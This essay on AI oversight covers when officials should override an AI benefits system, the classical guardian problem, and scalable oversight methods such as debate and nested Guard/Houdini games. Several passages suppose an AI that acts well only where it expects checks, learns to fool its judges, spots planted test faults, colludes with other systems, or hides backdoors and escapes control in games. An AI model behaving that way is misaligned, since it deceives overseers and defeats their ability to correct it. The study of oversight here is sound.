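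The condition also settles much of the dispute between preemption and total evidence. The ratio h/f measures how strongly the official's objection suggests that the system is wrong, and p/(1 − p) gives the odds, before she objects, that it is right. In the example, the system is still right in about 61% of the cases she objects to. An official who weighed all the evidence correctly would therefore usually follow the system despite her doubt, as Raz would have advised.

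Some of her objections are more reliable than others, however. Suppose she finds a plain contradiction in the file, such as a wrong date, for 20% of the wrong outputs and 0.2% of the right ones. For another 40% of the wrong outputs and 4.8% of the right ones, she has only a general feeling that something is off. If she overrides only on plain contradictions, accuracy rises to 95.81%. This is a workable version of Lackey's selective policy, and the agency can check whether it works by recording the grounds for each override. Her vaguer doubts can still prompt a second look.

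When a question has more than two possible answers, overriding the system is harder to justify, because an official who correctly rejects its answer may choose another wrong one.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but a claims office should not. Let M be the harm done when a wrong output stands, and W the harm done when an override replaces a right one. Overriding reduces the expected harm only if

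(1 − p)hM > pfW, or equivalently h/f > [p/(1 − p)] × (W/M).

Suppose that wrongly refusing a disabled person is four times as harmful as wrongly paying someone who does not qualify, and that the system is right on 95% of both refusals and grants. When the official reviews a refusal, she might catch the more harmful mistake, so h/f has to exceed only 4.75. Her ratio of 12 is high enough, even though her overrides reduce accuracy. When she reviews a grant, she might introduce the more harmful mistake, so h/f has to exceed 76. She should therefore feel fairly free to overturn refusals but should almost never overturn a grant on her own judgement.

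The agency can also make false alarms less harmful. If an objection sends the file to a colleague for a fresh decision, a mistaken objection may only take up half an hour and cause a delay. Officials can then object on much weaker suspicions than they could if each objection reversed the decision.

### Whether people and AI do better together

An official working with an AI system will do better than the system alone only if her overrides do more good than harm, and experiments suggest that people's overrides often don't. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone covered 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself.

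In experiments where people were better than the AI, combining the two tended to beat either alone, but where the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. The override condition predicts this, since someone who is better at a task is likely to be better at telling when the machine is wrong. Combinations also did worse on decisions than on creative work such as writing, though few of the experiments involved creative work.

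These experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and most tested systems much weaker than today's. Better systems could make human-AI combinations more useful, for example by explaining themselves in ways that people can check. But with better systems, the AI is also more often the better partner, and the combinations did badly in those cases.

The 2026 study of skin doctors shows the same pattern with a newer system. In 219 cases, either the doctor's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both. The doctors got 48 of these right at first and 141 with the AI's help. They would have got 171 right if they had always taken its answer. In the study of tumour-cell estimates from the same year, the experts would have done slightly better without the AI.

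Neither study rules out a useful combination of person and system, because both gave the person the final say on every case. An agency could instead let the system decide the kinds of claim on which officials' overrides do harm, and let officials decide the kinds on which they do better than the system. It would need enough reliable data on outcomes to tell which kinds are which.

### What the formula leaves out

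The detection rate h is an average, and it can hide mistakes that the official never catches. Suppose the system gets five decisions in 100 wrong. Three are obvious slips, which she always catches, and two come from misread certificates, which she never catches, so her detection rate is 60%. The supplier then fixes the slips, because officials report them. The system is now right 98% of the time, but her detection rate has fallen to zero. If she still rejects 5% of its correct decisions, her review lowers accuracy to 93.1%, and she could not predict this from last year's figures.

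Always following the system would avoid that loss, but it would not help the patients of the clinic whose certificates the system misreads. The system may refuse their claims almost every time, even though it is right on 98% of claims overall.

The formula also treats the system's mistakes as accidents. The walker has reason to obey Raz's guide because the guide acts on the walker's reasons, and the definition of epistemic authority that Lange uses requires a source to be both able and prepared to help. A system with its own aims might be able to help but not prepared to. Suppose its training had given it a tendency to save money regardless of the rules. If it could predict which refusals officials check closely, it could make sure those were correct and confine its wrong refusals to the others.

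Its measured accuracy would then stay high, and under the formula, a high p means the official needs stronger grounds to override it. She would be most inclined to defer in the cases where deferring did the most harm. A good track record cannot rule this out, because a system that behaved well only when someone was likely to check would have the same record.

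## Who guards the guardians, and where a chain of checkers can end

The usual response to a checker who might be fooled, lazy or corrupt is to appoint another one. In the benefits agency, the reviewing system checks the claims system, and the official checks both. Her manager might reread some of her files, an auditor might inspect the manager's work, and a minister might answer for the auditor. If every checker needs a checker, the chain must go on forever, loop back on itself, or stop at someone whom nobody checks. No agency can pay for an endless chain. If the chain loops or stops, we need some reason to think that the people in the loop or at the end will do their job, and the classical answers to the guardian problem differ mainly over what that reason could be.

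### Character, rivalry and ownership

Plato thought the chain of checkers could end with guardians of good character. In the *Republic*, Socrates proposes to choose guardians young, educate them carefully and watch how they hold up under hardship, fear and temptation. Those who pass live without private wealth, so they have little to gain from abusing their position. Glaucon has such people in mind when he says that a guardian should not need a guard. But the chain can stop with them only because somebody has already checked them thoroughly, and a city that chooses badly has no other protection.

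In *Federalist No. 51*, a February 1788 essay defending the proposed American constitution, Madison assumed that rulers are not angels. He wanted to divide power among separate departments and give those who ran each one the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. This turns the chain of checkers into a circle in which each department watches the rest. Madison attached two conditions. Judges and the executive must not depend on the legislature for their pay, or their independence will be in name only, and each department's defences must match the danger it faces.

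A benefits agency could copy this by setting up two offices, one that gets credit for every wrongful refusal it overturns and another for every overpayment it finds. Each would have a reason to expose what the other preferred to overlook. If the director whose decisions they criticise also sets their budgets, they fail Madison's test about pay, as an auditor does when the company it audits chooses and pays it. Rivals also check each other only where their interests conflict, so neither office would gain anything by reporting that the agency takes eight months to answer a letter.

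In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz proposed that a chain of checkers can end with an owner. People who work as a team are tempted to slack, because each gets only part of the benefit of his own effort. A firm can appoint someone to watch them, but that person may slack too. Alchian and Demsetz suggested letting the monitor keep whatever is left after the firm has paid everyone else. If she watches badly, she loses her own money, so nobody needs to watch her.

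The economist David Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, points out, however, that such an owner pays the workers out of her own pocket. If their wages depend on her report of how hard they worked, she gains by denying that they worked at all, at least when she does not expect to deal with them again. The idea suits a public agency even less, because ownership gives a checker a reason to look carefully only for mistakes that cost her money. A director who kept the unspent part of the budget would look hard for overpayments and ignore wrongful refusals, since the claimants would bear the loss.

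### Hurwicz's ways out

Juvenal asked who will guard the guardians. If nobody is trustworthy, this seems to require an infinite number of guards, which Hurwicz noted in his Nobel lecture is not usually available. But he also observed that people follow and enforce many rules tolerably well, and he tried to explain how.

Hurwicz first argued that rules do not enforce themselves just because they produce a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only his own behaviour. Those who claim otherwise, he replied, consider only legal moves. A clerk may have nothing to gain by choosing wrongly between "grant" and "refuse" but a lot to gain by taking a bribe. Hurwicz's "true game" includes everything people can do, legal or not, and enforcement succeeds when illegal moves are less attractive than legal ones in that game. He did not require legal moves to be more attractive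 whatever other people do, because even a law-abiding person may find honesty unprofitable when everyone else is cheating.

Hurwicz then described several ways to make illegal moves unattractive without an endless chain of guards. Some need no guard, such as spikes that slash the tyres of a driver who leaves a car park by the wrong exit. Others rely on people he called intervenors, who believe in the rules and have enough power, money or public respect to discourage misconduct below them. Plato's guardians would be intervenors. Hurwicz thought such people were perhaps rare but did exist, and gave the example of judges who honestly try to apply the constitution.

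Elections can work even without intervenors. Suppose the police are corrupt and their supervisors do nothing about it. If the supervisors are elected, voters can vote them out, which gives them a reason to control the police. The voters are also the people the police are supposed to protect, so they suffer when the system fails. Hurwicz also described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share up to theirs. Senior judicial officials ended the arrangement with a sting operation. The arrests advanced the officials' careers and protected them from blame, so they did not need to be unusually virtuous to act.

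Hurwicz's simplest example is a circle of three guards. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. He said the circle works if being watched is enough to make a guard honest. That is a large assumption, since the three could agree to divide the treasure. He called his evidence "casual empiricism" and claimed only that some societies can avoid an endless chain of guards for some rules. He cited Prohibition as a law that nobody managed to enforce.

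### Deals between the checker and the checked

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a 1985 working paper that became a journal article in 1986, the economist Jean Tirole studied what happens when a supervisor and the worker she supervises can make a private agreement. His model also includes an owner, who cannot tell whether a job was difficult or easy. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that it was easy, which she can hide but cannot forge. The worker earns more when the owner believes the job was difficult, so he wants her to hide the proof.

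Suppose a worker will lose $300 if the owner sees proof that his supervisor has found. If the owner pays the supervisor $100 for such proof, the worker can offer her $200 to lose it, and both come out $100 ahead. To prevent this, the owner has to pay her at least $300 or make the worker's pay depend less on her report. Either remedy reduces the owner's profit, so a supervisor is worth less to an organisation than her skill at finding things out would suggest. Tirole argued that such coalitions can greatly reduce both supervisors' effort and how much they report.

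Later work has narrowed this conclusion. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, found that the possibility of a deal costs the owner nothing extra when the supervisor monitors how hard the worker tries and reports hard evidence. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, considered a worker who pays the supervisor in advance to stop looking, which leaves no evidence to hide. They concluded that the owner can ignore this danger if looking is cheap and likely to find evidence.

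A deal does not have to involve money. The official in the benefits office could let her colleagues' weaker decisions through, and they could refrain from complaining about her backlog, without anyone mentioning an arrangement. The person she checks may also threaten her. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) analyses an agent who can punish anyone who informs on him. If the authorities investigate only after a complaint, he learns from the investigation that someone complained, and in a small office he can guess who. The authorities therefore have to make their response less revealing, for example by sometimes investigating when nobody has complained.

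*Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) extends the analysis from one supervisor to an endless series of them. In the model, the first monitor can spend money to find out whether someone has committed a crime. If she makes an accusation, a second monitor can investigate whether she had any proof, a third can investigate the second, and so on. Nobody has any scruples, investigations sometimes fail, and a monitor who catches the previous person in the chain can take a bribe to stay silent.

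A monitor can profit from staying silent unless the reward for exposing someone is at least as large as the punishment that person will suffer. But a large reward tempts the monitor to accuse people without investigating, so he has to face a heavy punishment if the next monitor exposes him. The next monitor's reward must match that punishment, which tempts her in the same way. Rewards therefore have to keep rising along the chain. By Strulovici's formula, if an investigation costs $100 and succeeds half the time, and no reward can exceed $10,000, rewards must grow by at least 0.5% with each monitor. They would exceed $10,000 after about 920 monitors.

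No real chain is that long, but a short one fails for a simpler reason. If the last monitor will not investigate honestly, the one before can make false accusations without fear and has no reason to spend money finding the truth. The same is then true of each earlier monitor, back to the first. Strulovici concludes that "no one" will guard the guardians when rewards have a limit and neighbouring monitors can make deals.

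This strong result depends on strong assumptions. Most people have some scruples, and Strulovici reads his theorem as showing how much institutions depend on ethical behaviour. He also grants that two or more monitors at each level might find it harder to collude. But his argument counts against the hope that adding levels can replace honesty altogether. He thinks Hurwicz's circle is especially open to collusion, because each guard has some indirect control over the one who watches him. An honest person at the end of a chain is valuable beyond the checking she does herself, because everyone before her has reason to fear being caught.

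### Paying a checker to find planted faults

A checker may also neglect the work without making a deal with anyone. Rahman gives the example of a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night but is too busy to check his work. If she pays him extra for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, he can make that report without counting the money. If she pays him a flat wage, he no longer has a reason to lie, but he still has no reason to count.

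In Rahman's solution, Ann occasionally takes money from the till in secret. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he does not. Bob cannot tell which answer will earn his wage unless he counts the money. Planted faults therefore give checkers a reason to look, as well as a measure of how well they do it.

The arithmetic shows how large the payment has to be. Suppose that looking at a file costs the checker k in time and effort, that the agency plants a fault in a share s of the files, and that it pays a bonus B for each planted fault she reports. If she looks at every file and catches every plant, she gains sB − k per file on average. If she passes everything unread, she gains nothing. Looking pays only if

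B > k/s.

With k = $1 and s = 2%, the bonus must exceed $50. If she notices only 60% of the plants when she looks, it must exceed about $83.

The bonus alone will not make her look, because she could report a fault in every file without opening any of them. She would then collect every bonus and save herself the effort. The agency therefore has to penalise false reports. With a penalty F for each one, reporting everything brings her sB − (1 − s)F per file, and honest checking is better if

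F > k/(1 − s),

or about $1.02 in this example. The sum assumes that every file without a planted fault is sound. In practice the agency would have to waive the penalty when she found a real mistake, and it would be foolish not to pay her for it.

Rahman's own contract avoids fines by paying for correct answers of both kinds. In his model, a monitor called Robinson watches a worker called Friday, whom the owner occasionally and secretly tells to slack off. If a unit of effort is worth $1 and Friday has orders to slack 2% of the time, Robinson gets $50 for correctly reporting that Friday slacked and about $1.02 for correctly reporting that he worked. Honest monitoring earns Robinson $2 on average, or $1 after subtracting his effort. Giving the same answer every time also earns him an average of $1, without any effort, whichever answer he picks. Since both options leave him equally well off,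 slightly higher payments make honesty the better choice.

Besides airports that test checkers in secret, Rahman mentions police departments that drop wallets of marked money near patrol officers and shops that hire "mystery shoppers" to report on their staff. These cases show that secret tests are practical, but they don't show that checkers respond to bonuses as the theory predicts.

Rahman's 2012 article also offers an answer to the regress. Suppose that Bob starts weighing the coins instead of counting them. If weighing would miss some kind of mismatch, Ann can create one of that kind and catch him. If weighing would catch everything that counting would, she has no reason to object. The same reasoning applies if Bob then finds a shortcut for weighing, and the series ends if he has only a limited number of ways to do the job. But Ann must be able to create every kind of mismatch that matters,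 so this scheme would also miss the misread certificates.

The scheme fails if the checker can recognise the planted files. If they all carry a recent scanning date, the official can look for that date, collect every bonus and ignore the other files, and her detection rate will look perfect. Raising the bonus makes this worse, because it gives her more reason to learn what planted files look like. She could also bribe whoever writes them. Rahman acknowledges that the contract breaks down if Friday tells Robinson what the owner asked him to do, and that nothing in it can stop Robinson from paying Friday for this information.

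Planting faults rarely also requires very large bonuses. If the agency plants a fault in only one file in 1,000, the bonus has to exceed $1,000. The average cost per file stays the same, but few public bodies would pay a clerk $1,000 for spotting a wrong date, and the temptation to cheat grows with the bonus. Planting more faults lowers the bonus needed but takes up more of everyone's time.

Finally, the checker has to trust the person who runs the tests. Ann could save Bob's wage by lying about whether she took the money. Rahman describes a version with two workers in which all the payments pass between the workers and the monitor, so the owner has no financial reason to lie. He concludes that nobody needs to monitor the owner. That is true of cheating for money, but the head of a public agency may have other reasons to hide the results, such as an approaching election.

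### What another checker adds

Even honest and diligent checkers may add less protection than their number suggests. If three checkers each miss 10% of wrong decisions, all three will miss the same wrong decision only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time, or one in 1,000, provided their mistakes are independent.

Now suppose that all of them are blind to the same 5% of wrong decisions, perhaps because they learned the job from the same manual, and that each independently misses 10% of the rest. If b is the share they are all blind to, m the share of the rest that each one misses and n the number of checkers, together they miss

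b + (1 − b)mⁿ.

With three checkers this comes to about 5.1%, or 51 wrong decisions in 1,000.

| Checkers | Missed if mistakes are independent | Missed with a shared blind spot of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.001% |

The trouble comes from the checkers missing the same cases, although the blind spot also makes each one somewhat worse on her own. Even if each still missed exactly 10% of all wrong decisions, the three together would miss 5.01%. An agency that tested them separately would find that each catches 90% of wrong decisions, and could easily expect the three together to miss only one in 1,000. To find the overlap, it has to give them the same cases and compare which ones they miss. The same applies to AI reviewers, which may share blind spots if their developers trained them on similar material.

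A fourth checker with the same blind spot would reduce the 51 missed decisions to 50. A mediocre one who missed 40% of everything, but whose mistakes were unrelated to the others', would reduce them to about 20. So the agency would gain more from someone who works differently than from another expert reader of files. For example, a clerk could phone a few clinics to confirm what their certificates said.

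Extra checkers also raise more false alarms. If each one wrongly objects to 2% of sound decisions, independently of the others, and one objection is enough to stop a decision, three checkers will stop nearly 6% of sound decisions. The agency could require all three to object before it stops a decision, but then even independent checkers who each catch 90% of mistakes would together let 27% of mistakes through.

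Checkers further along the chain also have fewer mistakes to find. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong and the first checker removes 45 of them. One in 20 of the claims she sees is wrong, compared with one in 191 for the second checker. If checking a claim costs $1 and the agency pays only for real mistakes, the bonus needed to make checking worthwhile rises from $20 to $191 per mistake. The last person in a long chain therefore has the weakest reason to check, unless the agency plants mistakes for her to find.

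### When the guardian is the more capable party

Plato, Madison and the economists mostly had in mind guardians about as capable as the people they answered to. Plato's method would work poorly on a guardian far more capable than those people. The founders of his city could watch a child grow up, and they knew from their own lives what fear and greed look like. People who train an AI system have much less evidence to judge by, and a system that understands a test of character might pass it whatever its character is.

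Rivalry looks more promising, since one highly capable system might expose faults in another that no person could find unaided. But whoever acts on the accusation must still be able to tell whether it is sound. Madison wanted each department's defences to match the danger of attack, and an official who has the legal right to object but cannot follow the argument has no such defence. The two systems must also have a reason to oppose each other. Tirole's worker had to offer his supervisor money, whereas two systems with the same aims might overlook each other's faults without payment.

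A circle of guards that includes people is no stronger than its least capable guard. If guard 1 cannot understand what guard 3 does, guard 3 is in effect unwatched. Physical barriers avoid this problem, because cutting off a system's power to issue payments does not require anyone to follow its reasoning. But a barrier's designer has to anticipate the ways around it. Hurwicz gave the example of some tribes in Washington state that once punished offenders by leaving them without a boat on an island too far out to swim from. The punishment would fail against an offender who could swim farther than the tribe expected.

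Planted faults work better, because Ann does not have to be good at counting to know that the till is short when she took the money herself. An official who could never find one wrong figure in a 300-page file can change a figure and see whether the reviewing system notices. A machine also does not get bored, so getting it to make the effort that Rahman's bonus pays for is less of a problem. But a more capable system is likely to be better at recognising plants, and the faults that people can invent may be easier to find than the ones a highly capable claims system would make. A program also has no use for $50, so its developers would have to reward it in training instead, and then find out whether it had learned to look for faults or only for plants.

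Hurwicz's voters may be the most useful model for the end of the chain. They don't need to understand police work to notice that burglaries continue, and they can dismiss the people responsible without being able to do the job themselves. The model works only where people can see the harm done to them. A claimant who doesn't know that the system misread her certificate can't see that her refusal was a mistake. The model also works only while dismissal remains possible. A benefits agency that has let its last experienced caseworkers go may still have the right to switch off the reviewing system, but it will have nobody to do the work.

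## How a weaker judge can check a stronger AI system

Voters can judge the police without knowing how to investigate a burglary, because it is often easier to check a result than to produce it. A finished sudoku takes a minute to check, even for someone who could not have solved it. Scalable oversight methods try to use this difference to let a weaker judge reliably supervise a stronger AI system. In most of them, AI systems help the judge by breaking a question she cannot answer into smaller ones that she can.

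The judge's verdict may decide whether an answer takes effect. Developers can also use the verdict to train the system, by rewarding answers that the judge accepts. The judge's mistakes matter more in training, because a system that is rewarded when it fools the judge may learn to do so.

### Consultancy, debate and recursive assistance

Suppose the claims system proposes to refuse a claim because the claimant received £900 in March, which is over the monthly limit. But £400 of this was back pay for work in January, and the rules count back pay in the month the claimant did the work. The official has ten minutes to check the proposed refusal, and the letter showing that the £400 was back pay is on page 212 of a 300-page file.

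In consultancy, one AI adviser argues for an answer and the official can question it. An adviser arguing for refusal could quote the March bank statement, explain the limit and answer every question truthfully, and the official would still miss the mistake unless she thought to ask about back pay. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in this position. It also reports that in a 2023 experiment by Julian Michael and colleagues, where people played the adviser, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

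In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, a second AI system argues for the opposite answer. It can point to the letter on page 212, so the official has to read only that letter instead of the whole file. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. But a dishonest debater might offer a 40-step calculation containing a mistake that its opponent cannot find. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem and have designed more elaborate forms of debate to reduce it.

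In recursive assistance, AI systems help the official with parts of the question. She could ask one helper to list every payment in March, another to find documents explaining each payment, and a third to find the rule on back pay. If she could not check one of these answers herself, she could divide that task further and get help with the parts. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues proposed a version called iterated amplification, and Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which models trained to predict people's judgements help to supervise the next model. Both depend on dividing the question without losing the important part. For example, the official would still refuse the claim if she never asked what the payments were for.

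Shared blind spots limit all of these methods. Two debaters who both misread the clinic's certificates will argue from the same misreading.

### When debate helps

Early results on debate were mixed. Michael and colleagues in 2023, and Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, had debaters argue about a text the judge could not see, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Khan's group also found that judges became less accurate as the consultant became more capable, because they agreed with it more often. Because the debaters could quote the hidden text, they gave the judge evidence as well as testing arguments. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues gave weak AI judges the same information as the debaters, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

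The largest recent study with people is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which included 507 participants across five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, one true and one false, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Among judges who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who questioned a single adviser, assigned to argue for either the true or the false statement, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

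Guessing would have been right half the time, so debate mostly moved people from worse than chance to slightly better. They started so low partly because about half of them held a mistaken general belief about the topic. The two groups also began ten points apart. If we compare only their final scores, the gap is about nine points, which could easily be random variation with roughly 100 people in each experiment. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to related questions the debaters had not discussed, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

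Results with AI judges were no clearer. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall might be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests when debate is likely to help. In its version of debate, one AI system solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defends its solution. A critic says whether it agrees, and a weaker AI judge decides whether the solution is right. Neither the solver nor the critic is assigned a position to defend. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the solver argues alone, using five pairings of stronger and weaker models. In three pairings, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.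 It made no difference in the other two.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairings where debate failed, the judge treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself and did less checking after the critic spoke. This resembles Goldman's problem of the novice with two experts, in which a second expert helps if her objection gives the novice something to verify. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, and with only five pairings, the researchers can't tell whether debate succeeded because of these conditions or because the models were more capable.

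The successful judges improved mostly by catching more mistakes. Their acceptance rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many right ones as before. An overseer needs a higher detection rate without more false alarms for her overrides to help. Rounds of argument after the critic's opening statement added almost nothing. If this holds outside programming and puzzles, the benefits agency could skip the debate and ask for one good objection that cites a page number.

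That condition is very uncertain, because programs and puzzles have answers that researchers can score automatically. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers it premature to rank oversight methods for AI agents in real use, where much of the work is open-ended and individual steps often have no answer to check against.

### Simple deference as the baseline

An agency that wants accurate decisions can always skip the oversight method and follow the AI system's advice. In many debate experiments, a judge who always agreed with the adviser would be right only half the time, because the researchers assign the adviser the wrong answer in half the cases. Real systems choose their own answers, an arrangement researchers call open consultancy. Because those answers are usually right, following them is a much harder baseline for an oversight method to beat.

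In the debates that Carro and colleagues ran, the human judges reached 57.6% accuracy, while GPT-5.2 answered questions from the same set with about 85% accuracy before it saw any debate. A person who copied GPT-5.2's answers would have done far better than one who followed the arguments.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether people given simple forms of help could do better than if they just deferred to the AI. In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants could discuss the question with a chatbot that they knew was right most of the time. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the chatbot's answer was right on three out of four.

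Participants were right 71% of the time after the discussion, compared with 75% for the model alone. Half of them had also read AI-written arguments for both answers, a kind of one-round debate. This did not reliably raise their overall accuracy, but it made them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Some participants noticed the model contradicting itself. In 72 conversations, the participant ended up right although the model's original answer was wrong, but in 20 of those the model had switched to the right answer and argued for it.

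In the second, more demanding study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read the model's answer and then had about 20 minutes to research the question online. Half also received a list of points to look up, written by the model to help them check its answer. The group with the list got 73% right and the group without it got 74%, again close to the model's 75%. Ten other people, who researched the questions without seeing the model's answers, got 73%. Two of these ten outscored all 106 freelancers, but a group of ten is too small to show that working alone is better.

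After their online research, participants were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. If a wrong answer contains five claims and four are true, someone who looks up three may well find them all true and conclude that the answer is right. An official with the March bank statement could spend her ten minutes confirming the payment, the date and the limit, and become more confident in the wrong decision with each check. She would do better to ask what would have to be true for the refusal to be wrong, and look for that first.

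Participants in the first study talked to GPT-3.5, and the second study used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so both models are old. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested checklist points were likely to be useful, so newer systems could write better checklists. But newer systems are also right more often, which raises the score a person has to beat. The researchers say their results are only weak evidence about how promising scalable oversight is in general, because they tested only simple methods.

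In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues offer a less encouraging explanation of this result. They suggest that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and followed the model when they did not. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A person knows the answers to 20 of the questions, and the system gets 16 of those right. She can correct the other four and raise the score to 84 without judging the system's reasoning. Once the system also gets those four right, she can no longer improve its score.

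As evidence, Recchia and colleagues report that people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because people also ask more about questions they find hard. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern on questions about a text, so something else may have helped people there.

Deference is only a baseline for accuracy. If developers train a system on the verdicts of someone who always accepts its answers, they will reward its mistakes as much as its successes. A method that slightly lowers accuracy in ordinary use might therefore be worth using if it catches a system that has started to deceive people. Its designers would have to show that it does, which requires a different test from the ones above.

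### Engels and colleagues' model

Engels and colleagues used their Elo ratings to predict how well oversight works as the capability gap grows. In each game, every AI model gets one rating as the overseer, or Guard, and another as the system trying to evade it, or Houdini. They measure general ability using Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different models.

Their model links the game rating to general ability by a line with two flat ends. If g is a system's general rating, its rating in a game is

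E₁, if g is below g₁;
E₁ + α(g − g₁), if g is between g₁ and g₂;
E₂, if g is above g₂.

A system with general ability below g₁ is too weak to play the game at all, like a toddler at chess. Above g₂, it already plays as well as anyone can, as in noughts and crosses, so more ability doesn't help. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general ability adds α points to the game rating. This relationship differs for Guards and Houdinis, so a more capable system might become much better at hiding a fault but only slightly better at finding one.

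To test this shape, Engels and colleagues had language models write programs that play a counting game. Players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Programs from weak models played badly, those from stronger models did steadily better, and the improvement stopped once models found the perfect strategy. A few models did not fit this pattern well.

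The researchers then ran four games that resemble oversight more closely.

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify one hidden killer | Helped both sides, the villagers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must choose the true side | Helped the judge but not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault deliberately hidden in a program | Helped both sides, the attacker more | 10.0% |
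| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Helped the Guard but not the escaping AI | 9.4% |

The figures for Wargames and Backdoor Code are close to the chance of about 9% that ordinary Elo gives a player who is 400 points behind, but the 400-point gap in the table is in general ability, which translates into a different gap in each game. The estimates also assume that the Guard can use intermediate systems, with the best number of steps for that game. Debate's figure is much higher than the rest, but a judge would win half the time by tossing a coin.

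These results have several limitations. The strongest model in the study had a general rating of 1,377 and the weakest 1,103, so no two models were 400 points apart, and the figures in the table extend the fitted lines beyond the data. The models were instructed to deceive, and pretending to escape from a simulated company is easier than actually escaping. The hidden faults in Backdoor Code were often obvious to people. A Guard in that game would also never lose if it called every program suspicious, so the results don't measure false alarms.

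Recchia and colleagues raise a different objection to the favourable trend in debate. The questions stayed equally hard while the judges became more capable, so the better judges may have known more of the answers. If so, their success would not carry over to questions that are too hard for them. The debaters also always opposed each other, whereas capable systems might cooperate to mislead the judge.

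### Overseeing in steps

Nested scalable oversight replaces one large gap in capability between overseer and AI system with several smaller ones, which may be easier to bridge. Each system, once its own overseer has succeeded, oversees a more capable one. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each step to get the overall chance.

Suppose that the final system is 1,000 points above the first Guard in general ability, and that each point of general ability adds one point to either side's game rating. Suppose also that the game favours the Guard, so that a Guard would have a rating 500 points higher than a Houdini with the same general ability. With n equal steps, the Houdini's advantage at each one is 1,000/n − 500 points, and the chance that every step succeeds is

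[1 / (1 + 10^((1000/n − 500)/400))]ⁿ.

| Steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 72% | 38% |
| 5 | 85% | 44% |
| 10 | 91% | 39% |

Shorter steps are safer, but each one adds another chance to fail, so five steps work best in this example. Even then, oversight fails more often than it succeeds. Without the Guard's 500-point advantage, going from one step to five lowers the success rate from 0.3% to less than 0.1%. Nesting therefore cannot fix a kind of oversight that favours the system being overseen. It is useful where checking is easier than evading the check, which developers would have to establish first.

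The calculation also assumes that a system becomes trustworthy once its Guard has won. But losing a game does not make a system honest, and it might behave well only until it is overseeing the next game. The multiplication also assumes that the steps are independent. If the first system misses a certain kind of deception and the second learns from the first, the same deception could pass at every later step.

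Repeating the process adds to the risk. If oversight of each new generation of AI systems has a 5% chance of failing, and any failure is permanent, the chance of avoiding failure falls below half after 14 generations. Engels and colleagues suggest estimating this "half-life" of control, although their games are too simple to provide the numbers needed.

### Pooling weak reviewers

Several weak reviewers may notice more than one reviewer would. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, groups of human judges who combined their answers in a weighted vote raised their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% after a debate, the best result for people in the study. Groups of AI judges did not become reliably more accurate under any method of combining their answers, even with more judges. In panels of similar judges who discussed the question, correct minorities gave way more often than incorrect ones. Agencies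 that rely on panels should therefore collect each member's view before the discussion starts.

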